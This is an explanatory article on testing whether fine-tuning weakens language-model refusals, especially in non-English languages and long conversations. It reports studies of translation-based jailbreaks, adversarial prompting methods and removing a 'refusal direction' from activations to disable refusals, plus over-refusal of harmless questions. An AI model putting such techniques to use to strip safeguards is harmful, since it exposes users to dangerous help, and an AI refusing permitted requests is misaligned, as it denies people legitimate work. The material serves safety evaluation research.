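# Testing refusals after fine-tuning in other languages and in longer conversations

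## What a refusal regression test measures

A refusal regression test measures whether a change to a language model has made it answer more harmful requests. The developer gives the model the same set of harmful requests before and after the change and compares how many it answers. In software, a regression is something that worked until an update broke it. Here, what may break is the model's tendency to refuse requests for help with fraud or weapons, for example. The change is usually fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples to make it better at a particular job.

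Most of these tests are in English, and most consist of single questions. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets (78.5%) were only in English. People also use fine-tuned models in other languages and in conversations of many turns, where a turn is one user message and the model's reply. Whether an English, single-turn test is good enough for these uses depends on what it measures.

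### How a model learns to refuse, and how fine-tuning works

Language models learn to refuse late in training. In the first and longest stage, a model learns to continue text of every kind, and at that point it will continue a harmful request much as it continues anything else. Developers then collect harmful requests, pair each one with a refusal, and train the model to produce the refusal, which is how *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) defines safety training. Many also use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own replies and makes high-scoring ones more likely.

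*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes the result as a boundary between requests the model fully answers and requests it flatly declines. The boundary is never in quite the right place. One error is over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request that resembles a harmful one. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* attributes over-refusal to harmless wording in the harmful training requests, which the model learns to react to along with the harmful wording.

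OpenAI moved away from the hard boundary with GPT-5. Its newer method multiplies a score for helpfulness by a score for following the safety policy, so the model can earn a reward by giving general information and leaving out the dangerous detail. This makes testing harder because a reply can be safe without containing any words of refusal. The judge (the model or classifier that labels each reply) has to assess what information the reply reveals, not only whether it opens with an apology.

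Fine-tuning works much like refusal training. The developer supplies requests with the desired replies, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make those replies more probable. This doesn't take much data. OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of 10 examples and reports improvements from 50 to 100. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices alongside them. It replaces a layer's d × d weight matrix W with W + BA, where B is d × r and A is r × d. If r is 16 and d is several thousand, B and A together contain a tiny fraction as many numbers as W. On GPT-3, the method cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000. Neither full fine-tuning nor low-rank adaptation has anything built in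 to protect the refusals that the model learned earlier.

### Harmless data, weaker refusals

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data isn't harmful, as Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat for a single pass on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They then tested the models on 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that OpenAI and Meta prohibit. GPT-4 scored every reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. After training on Alpaca, the share of harmful replies rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. After Dolly, the shares were somewhat lower, at 23.9% and 12.1%. The system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) was the same before and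 after fine-tuning, so it cannot explain the rise. Mixing 500 safety examples into the Alpaca data reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's share to 19.7%, still well above the original 5.5%.

The effect was still present three years later, and it can be much larger. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the same 330-request benchmark on Llama 3.1 8B before and after full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples. The share of requests it answered rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. For Qwen2.5 7B, the share rose from 7.3% to 63.6%. These figures are not directly comparable with those of 2023, because Guo and colleagues used a different judge and trained for five passes, with a higher learning rate and smaller batches. Qi and colleagues had found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally make the damage worse.

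The training method matters at least as much. With LoRA, the same 100 examples left Llama at 2.4%, lower than before, while 5,000 examples took it to 44.8%. Qwen reached only 9.1% with LoRA and 5,000 examples. A developer who trains a small adapter on a little data may therefore see no loss of refusals, then see a large one after training on more data. Larger models can also be affected. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports a substantial increase in harmfulness after fine-tuning Qwen2.5 models of 14 and 32 billion parameters on Dolly.

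Researchers do not agree on how fine-tuning weakens refusals. In 2023 Qi and colleagues suggested that the model might forget its safety training, or that training for helpfulness conflicts with harmlessness. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues argued more specifically that refusal training mostly changes the first few words of a reply. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version of Llama-2-7B without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to between 2% and 16% when the experimenters started its reply with a refusal phrase. If refusal depends so heavily on the opening words, any training that teaches a model to open with an answer could make it refuse less often. The direct evidence for this comes from fine-tuning on harmful examples,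 and it is an inference that harmless data can have the same effect.

Guo and colleagues locate the damage in the last layers of the network. They argue that the fine-tuned model still computes a signal for refusal, but a stronger signal for compliance overrides it. Copying the final layer's activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the lead that refusal words had held over compliant words before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought compliance back to 0%, which suggests the model had not lost the underlying knowledge. A few unusual examples in the harmless dataset don't seem to cause most of the harm, because compliance stayed above 52% even when the researchers chose the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety training.

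*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers a rival explanation, in which the first steps of fine-tuning may avoid the weights that matter for safety, but the curvature of the training loss bends later steps towards them. The damage then grows with the fourth power of training time. That rate can only hold early in training. In the full fine-tuning of Llama 3.1, for example, compliance was no higher after 5,000 examples than after 100.

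These accounts might lead to different predictions about other languages. Opening words such as "I cannot" differ between languages, so a refusal that depends on them could plausibly survive in one language and fail in another. A switch in the last layers might control refusals in every language. Guo and colleagues worked in English and leave stability across languages as an open question.

### The usual test at work

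In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) tested carefully for lost refusals. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on three tasks in succession: completing code, summarizing German news, and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples and its own LoRA adapter, which they merged into the model before starting the next task. They ran all six task orders.

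The safety test used 240 direct requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful prompts, leaving out the copyright items. A classifier built for HarmBench judged each reply harmful or safe. The share of harmful replies is the compliance rate, called the attack success rate in papers on adversarial testing. After the last task, the test also included requests from AdvBench, JailbreakBench and the toxic part of OR-Bench. All the requests are in English, and each is sent without any earlier conversation.

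| Order of training | Mistral, compliance (%) | Llama, compliance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.1 | 5.8 |
| Code, German, science | 76.2 | 43.3 |
| German, code, science | 74.6 | 52.1 |
| Code, science, German | 73.8 | 33.8 |
| Science, code, German | 62.5 | 27.9 |
| German, science, code | 67.1 | 24.6 |
| Science, German, code | 57.9 | 19.6 |

Compliance rose in every order, but by very different amounts. On Llama, science questions seemed nearly harmless as the first task, with compliance at 10.4% afterwards, but compliance averaged 47.7% when they came last. A test after one round of fine-tuning is therefore a poor guide to how the same data will affect a model that has already been through other rounds. Compliance also didn't rise after every task. In one order, Mistral's compliance was 72.9% after two tasks and fell to 57.9% after the code task.

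The German task, on its own as the first task, raised compliance with harmful English requests from 52.1% to 68.3% on Mistral and from 5.8% to 28.7% on Llama, so an English test can detect damage from German data. The models were not tested on harmful requests in German, the language most likely to matter to users of a German summarizer, so how they would respond to them is unknown. The paper lists conversations of several turns as future work.

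Most of the paper concerns prevention. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado mixed 500 examples into each task, 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with answers. In one condition, the model learned the supplied replies. In another, which they call distillation, it learned to match the original model's output probabilities on the same examples. Another combined the two. They measured over-refusal on 500 difficult but harmless questions from OR-Bench. The figures below are averages over three of the six orders.

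| Condition | Mistral, compliance (%) | Mistral, over-refusal (%) | Llama, compliance (%) | Llama, over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 72.4 |
| Task data only | 69.6 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 11.1 |
| With supplied replies | 1.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 77.2 |
| With distillation | 46.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 74.9 |
| With both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 72.3 |

Training on supplied replies clearly gave the best results on harmful requests, but it also left Mistral refusing two thirds of a set of harmless questions. The developer would not have noticed this from the model's performance on its new tasks, since Mistral's final score for code stayed between 53.2 and 54.1 in all four trained conditions. Distillation mostly preserved the model's earlier behavior, which for Mistral meant answering nearly half of the harmful requests.

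After fine-tuning on task data alone, Llama's over-refusal fell from 72.4% to 11.1%, while its compliance with harmful requests rose. Fine-tuning seems to have made the model more willing to answer any request that looked suspicious, harmful or not. A refusal regression test needs harmless questions to distinguish this general shift from a specific loss of caution about harm.

### Compliance, erosion and level gaps

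Some notation makes it easier to state what such a test leaves out. Let C(l, t) be the compliance rate in language l when the conversation has t turns: the number of harmful requests the model answers, divided by the number in the set. Erosion is the change in that rate across fine-tuning, in percentage points:

D(l, t) = C(l, t) after fine-tuning − C(l, t) before fine-tuning

A positive D means that the model now refuses less. The usual test yields one value, D(English, 1). Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also measured only this value, though unusually thoroughly, over six orders and four sets of requests.

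The automatic checks that companies have run on their customers' fine-tuned models do not report even that. OpenAI, which is winding down its fine-tuning platform, tests each fine-tuned model in 13 safety categories and blocks deployment if too many examples in a category fail. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a simulated conversation with the new model and a similar threshold. Both measure C only after training, so if the threshold were 10%, a model whose C rose from 1% to 9% would pass.

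A comparison between languages in a single model yields another quantity, the level gap: C(l, 1) − C(English, 1). Suppose a fine-tuned model answers 30% of harmful requests in some language and 15% in English. It is tempting to conclude that fine-tuning did extra damage in that language and that the English test missed it. But the gap may have been there all along. A little algebra shows how the two are related:

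gap after = gap before + D(l, 1) − D(English, 1)

Only the last two terms relate to fine-tuning, and a measurement taken only afterwards cannot separate them from the gap the model started with. Such a measurement can also hide erosion. If English stayed at 20% while another language rose from 5% to 20%, the fine-tuned model would show no gap, and the English test would have missed 15 points of erosion. The same reasoning applies to conversation length, with a three-turn test, for example, in place of the second language.

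Three patterns are worth keeping apart. The numbers here are invented, and "Language X" stands for any language other than English.

| Pattern | English, before → after (%) | D(English, 1) | Language X, before → after (%) | D(X, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal erosion | 5 → 15 | +10 | 20 → 30 | +10 |
| Larger erosion elsewhere | 5 → 15 | +10 | 20 → 50 | +30 |
| Erosion elsewhere, English flat or better | 5 → 4 | −1 | 20 → 45 | +25 |

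If fine-tuning erodes refusals equally in English and X, the English test correctly measures its effect in both. Speakers of X still have a less safe model than English speakers do, but that gap existed before fine-tuning, and whoever trained the original model is responsible for fixing it. If refusals erode more in X, the English test detects the problem but understates it. When the rise is 10 points in English and 30 in X, a developer who rejects any model with a 10-point rise is still protected, but one who tolerates 10 points unknowingly accepts 30.

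When results in English stay flat or improve, the developer sees a pass and the test misses any decline in other languages. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, found this pattern in one of their models and concluded that testing only in English gives "inadequate assurance". A change as small as the −1 in the table would mean nothing by itself, because safety scores also shift with the random seed and the sampling temperature, as *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) shows.

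Comparing values of D can mislead when models start with different refusal rates. Compliance cannot exceed 100%, so if a model already answered 90% of harmful requests, erosion can be 10 points at most. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's tests of their two main models, compliance across all six orders rose by 27.7 points on Llama and 16.6 on Mistral, which makes Llama look more fragile. But Llama refused 94.2% of the requests before training, while Mistral refused 47.9%. As a share of those initial refusals, the rise was about 29% for Llama and 35% for Mistral, which makes Mistral look more fragile.

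The practical ceiling on compliance may also be below 100%. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that more passes through the data did not necessarily raise the harmful share, probably because an overtrained model gets worse at answering all requests, including harmful ones. A small D in a language where compliance was high from the start may therefore mean only that compliance had little room to rise. Reporting C before and C after alongside D makes it possible to tell.

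## Refusal in 23 languages before any fine-tuning

Many language models refuse harmful requests far less often in some languages than in English, even before fine-tuning. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) measured how often three open-weight models refused harmful requests in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of them in high-resource languages, which have a lot of text available for training, and only 43.9% in low-resource languages, which have little. These figures don't measure how much fine-tuning erodes refusals, but a language's starting rate may affect how easily that happens.

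### The gap in three open models

The models were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, all from 2024. Aziz and colleagues classed a language as high-resource if it made up more than 1% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, medium-resource if it made up 0.1% to 1%, and low-resource if it made up less than 0.1%. In each language, every model received the same 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests, translated from English with Google Translate. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each reply was a refusal. The table gives the share of harmful requests each model refused.

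| Language or tier | Qwen (%) | Gemma (%) | Llama (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.5 | 97.9 | 92.7 |
| High-resource average (10 languages) | 85.6 | 94.5 | 83.5 |
| Medium-resource average (7) | 74.4 | 92.5 | 69.8 |
| Low-resource average (6) | 28.8 | 70.3 | 32.5 |
| Swahili | 22.9 | 86.2 | 38.6 |
| Burmese | 29.5 | 54.9 | 40.2 |
| Amharic | 4.4 | 72.7 | 9.8 |
| Yoruba | 43.5 | 66.6 | 20.8 |

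The amount of text isn't the whole explanation, since Gemma refused more often in Swahili than Llama did in German (86.2% against 81.3%).

Refusals of harmless requests averaged about 10% in the low-resource languages, so the models were still treating harmful and harmless requests differently. In Yoruba, however, Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful requests, its highest rate in any of the six low-resource languages, and 39.8% of harmless ones, so it was barely distinguishing between them. A test with only harmful requests would make Yoruba look like the safest of the six.

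The rates also depend on the judge. GPT-4o-mini was told to count garbled or irrelevant replies as non-refusals, so a model that writes a language badly can look compliant without giving any dangerous help. This may partly explain Qwen's 4.4% refusal rate in Amharic. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) reports severe corruption of the Amharic script in Qwen 2.5's replies. Human reviewers checked 600 of the low-resource replies for Aziz and colleagues and agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 92.5%. In most of the disagreements, GPT-4o-mini had classified as a refusal a reply that the reviewer considered an answer, so the true low-resource refusal rates are probably a little lower than in the table.

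That check didn't cover the other tiers, where the choice of judge can matter more. Llama refused 57.0% of harmful requests in Japanese when GPT-4o-mini judged the replies, but 95.3%, almost as many as in English, when the judge was PolyGuard, a multilingual safety classifier. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, had earlier given Llama the same 572 requests and got a figure of 75% by running another classifier on English translations of its replies. Llama's Japanese gap could therefore be anything from large to almost nothing. The gap in low-resource languages is more certain. In the four that another classifier, Qwen3Guard, could handle, using it changed each model's average by less than 4 points.

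### What has changed since 2023

Early work focused on commercial chatbots. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 gave harmful answers nearly half the time, compared with less than 1% in English. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, had native speakers translate 315 requests and found lower rates but a similar pattern. ChatGPT's replies were unsafe 14.9% of the time in low-resource languages and 4.3% in high-resource ones. For GPT-4, the rates were 10.2% and 3.6%.

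*The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) investigated the origin of the gap. Without safety training, Llama 2 gave harmful replies at similar rates in high-resource and low-resource languages, 77.4% and 80.4%. In the chat version, which Meta trained for safety, the rates were 35.6% and 57.0%. The gap grew from 3 points to 21 because safety training helped the high-resource languages much more. Further safety training on translated data did little for the low-resource languages. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of text in those languages in the model's first stage of training.

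Some commercial models have since closed most of the gap for plain requests. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025), Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter put 200 HarmBench requests to six models in ten languages. GPT-4o's unsafe rate ranged only from 3.0% to 8.0% and Claude Sonnet 4's from 1.5% to 6.0%, with English among Sonnet's least safe languages. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) also reports that translation alone no longer works well against models such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Open models, which outside developers can fine-tune most freely, have not closed the gap to the same extent. Llama 3.1 8B's unsafe rate ranged from 6.0% in English to 54.0% in Bengali.

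Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, reports a much larger gap in a commercial model. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. However, each language had only 14 prompts, so a single reply moves the rate by 7 points. The English prompts were blunt, while the others put the same intent in a culturally familiar setting such as folklore or history, so the comparison mixes language with framing. The judge looked for English refusal phrases and could have counted a refusal in Yoruba as compliance. Faruna defines the headline score as 1 minus the ratio of a language's refusal rate to the English rate, which would be 0.61 for Igala, but the published 0.55 is the difference between the two rates. The benchmark gives a good reason to test these languages properly, but it is weak evidence about the size of the gap.

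The ranking of languages can also change when a user tries to get around the safeguards. Atil and colleagues repeated their test with two published adversarial methods. The table shows their HarmBench results averaged over all six models.

| Type of request | Unsafe replies, four high-resource languages (%) | Unsafe replies, three low-resource languages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8.0 | 27.6 |
| Adversarial, method A | 52.0 | 36.8 |
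| Adversarial, method B | 62.0 | 64.5 |

Under method A, the unsafe rate in English rose from 7.2% to 57.8%, while in Telugu it fell slightly, from 31.5% to 29.0%. Atil and colleagues suggest that models understand unusual prompts better in high-resource languages and are therefore easier to mislead in them. They also left invalid replies out of the unsafe count, which makes any language that a model writes badly look safer. Under method B the two groups had nearly equal unsafe rates, so these averages show a clear reversal for only one of the methods. Similarly, Deng and colleagues found in 2023 that unsafe rates varied much less between tiers once they added a malicious instruction to the requests. A regression test should keep plain and adversarial requests apart, because pooling them could hide a gap in either direction.

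### From activations to a harmfulness score

To find out why models answer harmful requests in some languages, Aziz and colleagues looked at their internal activations. As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). These numbers are the activations. Let h(x) be the activations for the last token of prompt x at one chosen layer. The researchers averaged h(x) over a set of harmful prompts to get μ_H and over a set of harmless prompts to get μ_N. They then took the difference and scaled it to length 1:

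v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

This vector is the harmfulness direction, and it points from the harmless prompts towards the harmful ones. A prompt's harmfulness score is the distance its activations reach along that direction:

s(x) = h(x) · v

Here is an invented example with two numbers instead of thousands. If harmful prompts average (4, 3) and harmless prompts average (1, −1), the difference is (3, 4). Its length is 5, and dividing by that length gives v = (0.6, 0.8). The average harmful prompt then scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8, and the average harmless prompt scores 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2.

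Aziz and colleagues computed the direction v from the ten high-resource languages together. When they removed v from the activations, refusal of harmful requests in those languages fell to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in Gemma and Llama, so v affects refusal rather than just correlating with it.

The same direction also separated harmful from harmless prompts in low-resource languages. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. It was above 0.85 in most languages, including some in which the model rarely refused. The models therefore had some information about harm even when they answered harmful requests.

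A model can score harmful prompts above harmless ones and still fail to refuse them, because refusal seems to depend on how high the score is. Suppose a model refuses whenever the score is above 5. In English, harmful prompts score between 6 and 10 and harmless ones between 0 and 3, so the model refuses only the harmful ones. In another language every score is 4 points lower, so harmful prompts score between 2 and 6 and harmless ones between −4 and −1. Every harmful prompt still scores higher than every harmless one, so AUC is 1, but the model answers most of the harmful requests.

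The real scores followed a milder version of this pattern. In all three models, harmful prompts had lower average scores in low-resource languages. As the experimenters added more of v to Qwen's activations, refusals returned, but low-resource languages needed more of it before refusals peaked. A single fixed threshold is a useful simplification. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026), a benchmark of 18 languages, models refusal in the same way and calls the failure "subthreshold activation".

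### Recalibration with 32 examples of each kind

If the harm signal is present but too low, adjusting the threshold for each language should restore refusals. Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier on activations from high-resource languages, using ten directions instead of one, and calibrated it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language. If the classifier labels a prompt harmful, the system adds v to the activations while the model writes its reply. Otherwise it removes v. Neither step changes the model's weights.

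Across the six low-resource languages, the refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while the rate for harmless requests rose only from 9.9% to 12.7%. The difference between these two rates, which Aziz and colleagues call selectivity, increased in every model.

| Selectivity in low-resource languages (points) | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 15.3 | 60.1 | 26.6 |
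| Classifier with high-resource data only | 38.6 | 75.6 | 19.0 |
| With 32 + 32 target-language examples | 42.4 | 79.6 | 41.5 |

Most of the improvement for Qwen and Gemma came without any examples from the target language. Llama needed those examples, since the uncalibrated version made it worse. CAST, an older steering method, reached an average selectivity of 33.6 with the same data, about the same as doing nothing (34.0).

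Even after recalibration, the models' refusal rates were well below the 87.9% they reached in high-resource languages. In Gemma, 93.7% of the remaining failures were prompts that the classifier had wrongly labelled harmless, which better calibration could fix. In Qwen, 67.8% of the remaining failures happened after the classifier had correctly flagged the prompt and the system had added v. The clearest example is Amharic, where the classifier flagged 83.6% of harmful prompts but Qwen refused only 32.2%, so a low harmfulness score can't be the only problem there.

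### How good is the harm signal?

Wang and colleagues had shown that refusal works in much the same way across many languages. Removing a refusal direction extracted from English also broke refusals in 13 other languages. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai had the same effect, with compliance near or above 90%.

But they explained the gap between languages differently, as a failure to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Their evidence is the silhouette score, which is higher when each prompt's activations lie close to those of its own group and far from those of the other group. For Llama, the two groups were less distinct in German, with a score of 0.22, than in English, with a score of 0.50. But the score was higher in Yoruba (0.32) than in German, even though Llama complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German, so poor separation by this measure can't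 explain Llama's failure in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues also found that the harmful prompts a model answered lay between the harmless prompts and the refused ones, which is what a threshold would produce.

Refusal directions transfer less well to and from languages with less text. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5-14B. Adding the English direction cut compliance from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, but only from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. Directions computed from Bashkir or Tajik prompts had no reliable effect in any language.

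Oppong and colleagues measured how much of the English difference between harmful and safe prompts remains when both are in Twi, Hausa, Amharic or Swahili. In most combinations of model and language it was under 10%, although it was 27% for Llama in Swahili. These results can be consistent with an AUC above 0.85, because a small difference can still separate two groups if the scores within each group vary little. The results may also differ because Oppong and colleagues used different prompts and took the direction from English alone.

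The most direct challenge to Aziz and colleagues concerns their harmless prompts, which were ordinary instructions from Alpaca. These look nothing like requests for help with a crime, so a direction that separates the two might reflect topic or phrasing more than harm. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, trained a classifier on English activations and tested it in nine other languages. They did this once with Alpaca's instructions as the harmless prompts and once with XSTest, which contains both harmless questions that resemble harmful ones and harmful counterparts. These are some of the AUC values for Qwen2.5-7B.

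| Language | Ordinary harmless prompts | Look-alike harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

With look-alike prompts, the classifier was barely better than guessing in Amharic. A second model, Aya Expanse 8B, gave nearly the same results. Poor translation doesn't seem to be the main cause of the drop in AUC. The Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese translations were about equally good when translated back into English, yet AUC fell by 0.21 in Telugu and only 0.04 in Arabic and 0.02 in Vietnamese. Scores also tended to fall further in languages whose words the model splits into more tokens, but nine languages are too few to separate this from the effect of having less text.

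Balani and Panda describe both halves of their XSTest data as safe. This is probably a mistake, since the sizes they give, 200 and 250, match XSTest's unsafe and safe sets. If both halves were safe, the comparison would be meaningless. The harmful prompts also changed between the two conditions, so the look-alikes may not explain the whole drop. The study measured only the models' activations and didn't check their replies.

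Ifebi and colleagues paired each harmful prompt with a harmless one of the same structure and length, and trained a separate classifier in each language instead of carrying one over from English. AUC stayed at 0.85 or higher in languages such as Hindi and Swahili, and came close to chance only for Yoruba and Zulu, in the later layers. The information that separates harmful from harmless prompts may well be present in Swahili, but in a form that an English-trained classifier misses.

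Recognizing harm and refusing may also be separate steps. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) studied Sarvam-30B, a larger model built for Indian languages. The direction for harm was nearly the same in English and the Indian languages, but it was perpendicular to the change that produces the refusal. That would fit Qwen's failures to refuse requests it had classified correctly.

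The threshold explanation therefore works best for plainly harmful requests in languages that the model handles reasonably well. In Amharic the signal seems poor, and a lower threshold would probably make the model refuse many harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. After recalibration the model refused 12.7% of harmless requests, but those requests were all easy, so the result doesn't rule out this problem.

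### What an equal shift would do

If refusal works like a threshold, the same fine-tuning could cost more refusals in some languages than in others. The following calculation is an inference from the threshold account, and none of the studies above tested it. Suppose that the scores of harmful requests in each language follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that the model refuses every request above the threshold. If the average score is m above the threshold, the refusal rate is Φ(m), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now suppose that fine-tuning lowers every score by 0.5 in every language. Erosion is then:

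D = Φ(m) − Φ(m − 0.5)

The table starts from refusal rates that Aziz and colleagues measured and treats every non-refusal as compliance.

| Model and language | Refusal before, measured (%) | Refusal after, calculated (%) | Erosion, calculated (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, English | 97.9 | 93.7 | 4.2 |
| Gemma, Swahili | 86.2 | 72.2 | 14.0 |
| Gemma, Burmese | 54.9 | 35.3 | 19.6 |
| Qwen, Amharic | 4.4 | 1.4 | 3.0 |

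The internal change is identical in every row, but Burmese loses nearly five times as many points as English because many more of its harmful requests start just above the threshold. A developer who tested only in English would see a change of 4 points and might well accept the model. Amharic loses little because Qwen refused hardly any requests in it at the start. With a shift of this size, refusals fall most in languages where the model initially refuses about 60% of harmful requests, so the languages with the least text don't necessarily lose the most.

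For the same reason, a larger D in Burmese than in English wouldn't prove that fine-tuning did more internal damage in Burmese. To compare the damage, a researcher would have to convert both refusal rates back into distances from the threshold, which relies on assuming a normal distribution.

The prediction could easily fail. Training data in one language might lower scores mostly in that language. Fine-tuning might also leave the harm score alone and strengthen the pull towards compliance in the last layers, where Guo and colleagues located the damage in English. If that raised the threshold by the same amount in every language, the arithmetic would be the same. But a strong enough pull would eliminate refusals in every language, and English would then lose the most points because it started with the most. The multilingual studies above measured only differences in level between languages,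 so the prediction still has to be tested.

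## How harmful-request sets are made in several languages

To measure the erosion of refusals in a language other than English, a developer needs harmful requests in that language. Most researchers translate an English set, which is cheap and gives them the same requests in every language. But translation errors can make a model look safer or less safe than it is.

### The multilingual SORRY-Bench, step by step

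For their experiments on harmless fine-tuning, Hawkins and colleagues started with SORRY-Bench, a public collection of 440 harmful English requests on 44 topics, and made versions in Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. Any harm missing from the English set is therefore missing from the other eight. A fraud that relies on one country's payment system, for example, is unlikely to appear in any of them. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a benchmark organized by country, notes that translated sets in general inherit the harms of their English source.

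Hawkins and colleagues used Google Translate for the first draft of the translations because language models often refused to translate the requests. If a developer used a language model and dropped whatever it refused, the set would probably lose its most obviously harmful requests. Google Translate avoids that problem, but it can translate a slang word in the wrong sense or produce a sentence that no native speaker would write.

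Native speakers then reviewed the translations and rewrote them where the meaning differed from the English. This should catch the worst mistakes, but some reviewers change more than others. A Greek reviewer might make a stiff sentence more natural and the request clearer, while a Hindi reviewer leaves a similar sentence alone. The Greek and Hindi tests would then differ slightly in difficulty.

The model under test replies in the language of the request, and NLLB-200, a translation model with 3.3 billion parameters, translates the reply into English. The translation could drop a negation or make a garbled reply readable. English replies skip this step, so translation errors affect only the non-English side of any comparison with English. An English-language judge built for SORRY-Bench on Mistral-7B then decides whether the translated reply complies with the request, and its mistakes add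 to any translation errors.

Hawkins and colleagues don't expect imprecise translation to matter much, because a reader can usually tell even from a rough translation whether a reply complies. Deng and colleagues made the same argument in 2023. In their pilot study, GPT-4 and human reviewers agreed closely on which replies were unsafe (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). But both read English translations, so their agreement isn't evidence that the translations were faithful.

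*Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) has better evidence on back-translation. It judged replies in the original language, then translated them into English and judged them again. The average scores barely changed, but the two scores for individual replies correlated at only about 0.8. Back-translation therefore seems safe enough for measuring an overall compliance rate, but riskier for identifying which particular refusals disappeared.

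### How translation errors change the result

A mistranslated request affects the compliance rate and the erosion differently. Suppose that translation has broken a share q of the requests, so that they no longer ask for what the English asked for. Let C be the compliance rate on the sound requests, and b the share of broken ones that the judge counts as compliance. The measured rate is then:

C measured = (1 − q) × C + q × b

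If the same requests are broken before and after fine-tuning, and b doesn't change, the last term cancels out of the erosion:

D measured = (1 − q) × D

In an invented case, 10% of the requests are broken and true compliance rises from 20% to 50% after fine-tuning. If the broken requests are nonsense and never count as compliance, the measured rate rises from 18% to 45%. If translation has made them harmless, and the model answers them all and every answer counts as compliance, it rises from 28% to 55%. The measured levels differ by 10 points, but erosion is 27 points in both cases, slightly below the true 30. A regression test can therefore tolerate a moderate number of bad translations better than a comparison between languages can, provided the same translations are used before and after fine-tuning.

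Errors in translating the replies cancel less completely, because fine-tuning changes them. If a model starts writing longer or more fluent Irish, its replies become easier to translate.

### Human translation, native text and local adaptation

MultiJail is a public set of the 315 human-translated requests that Deng and colleagues used in 2023. Fifteen came from OpenAI's GPT-4 report, and the other 300 are the first sentences of adversarial conversations published by Anthropic. Besides English, the set covers Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. A second group of native speakers checked a random sample of the translations, with a target pass rate above 97%.

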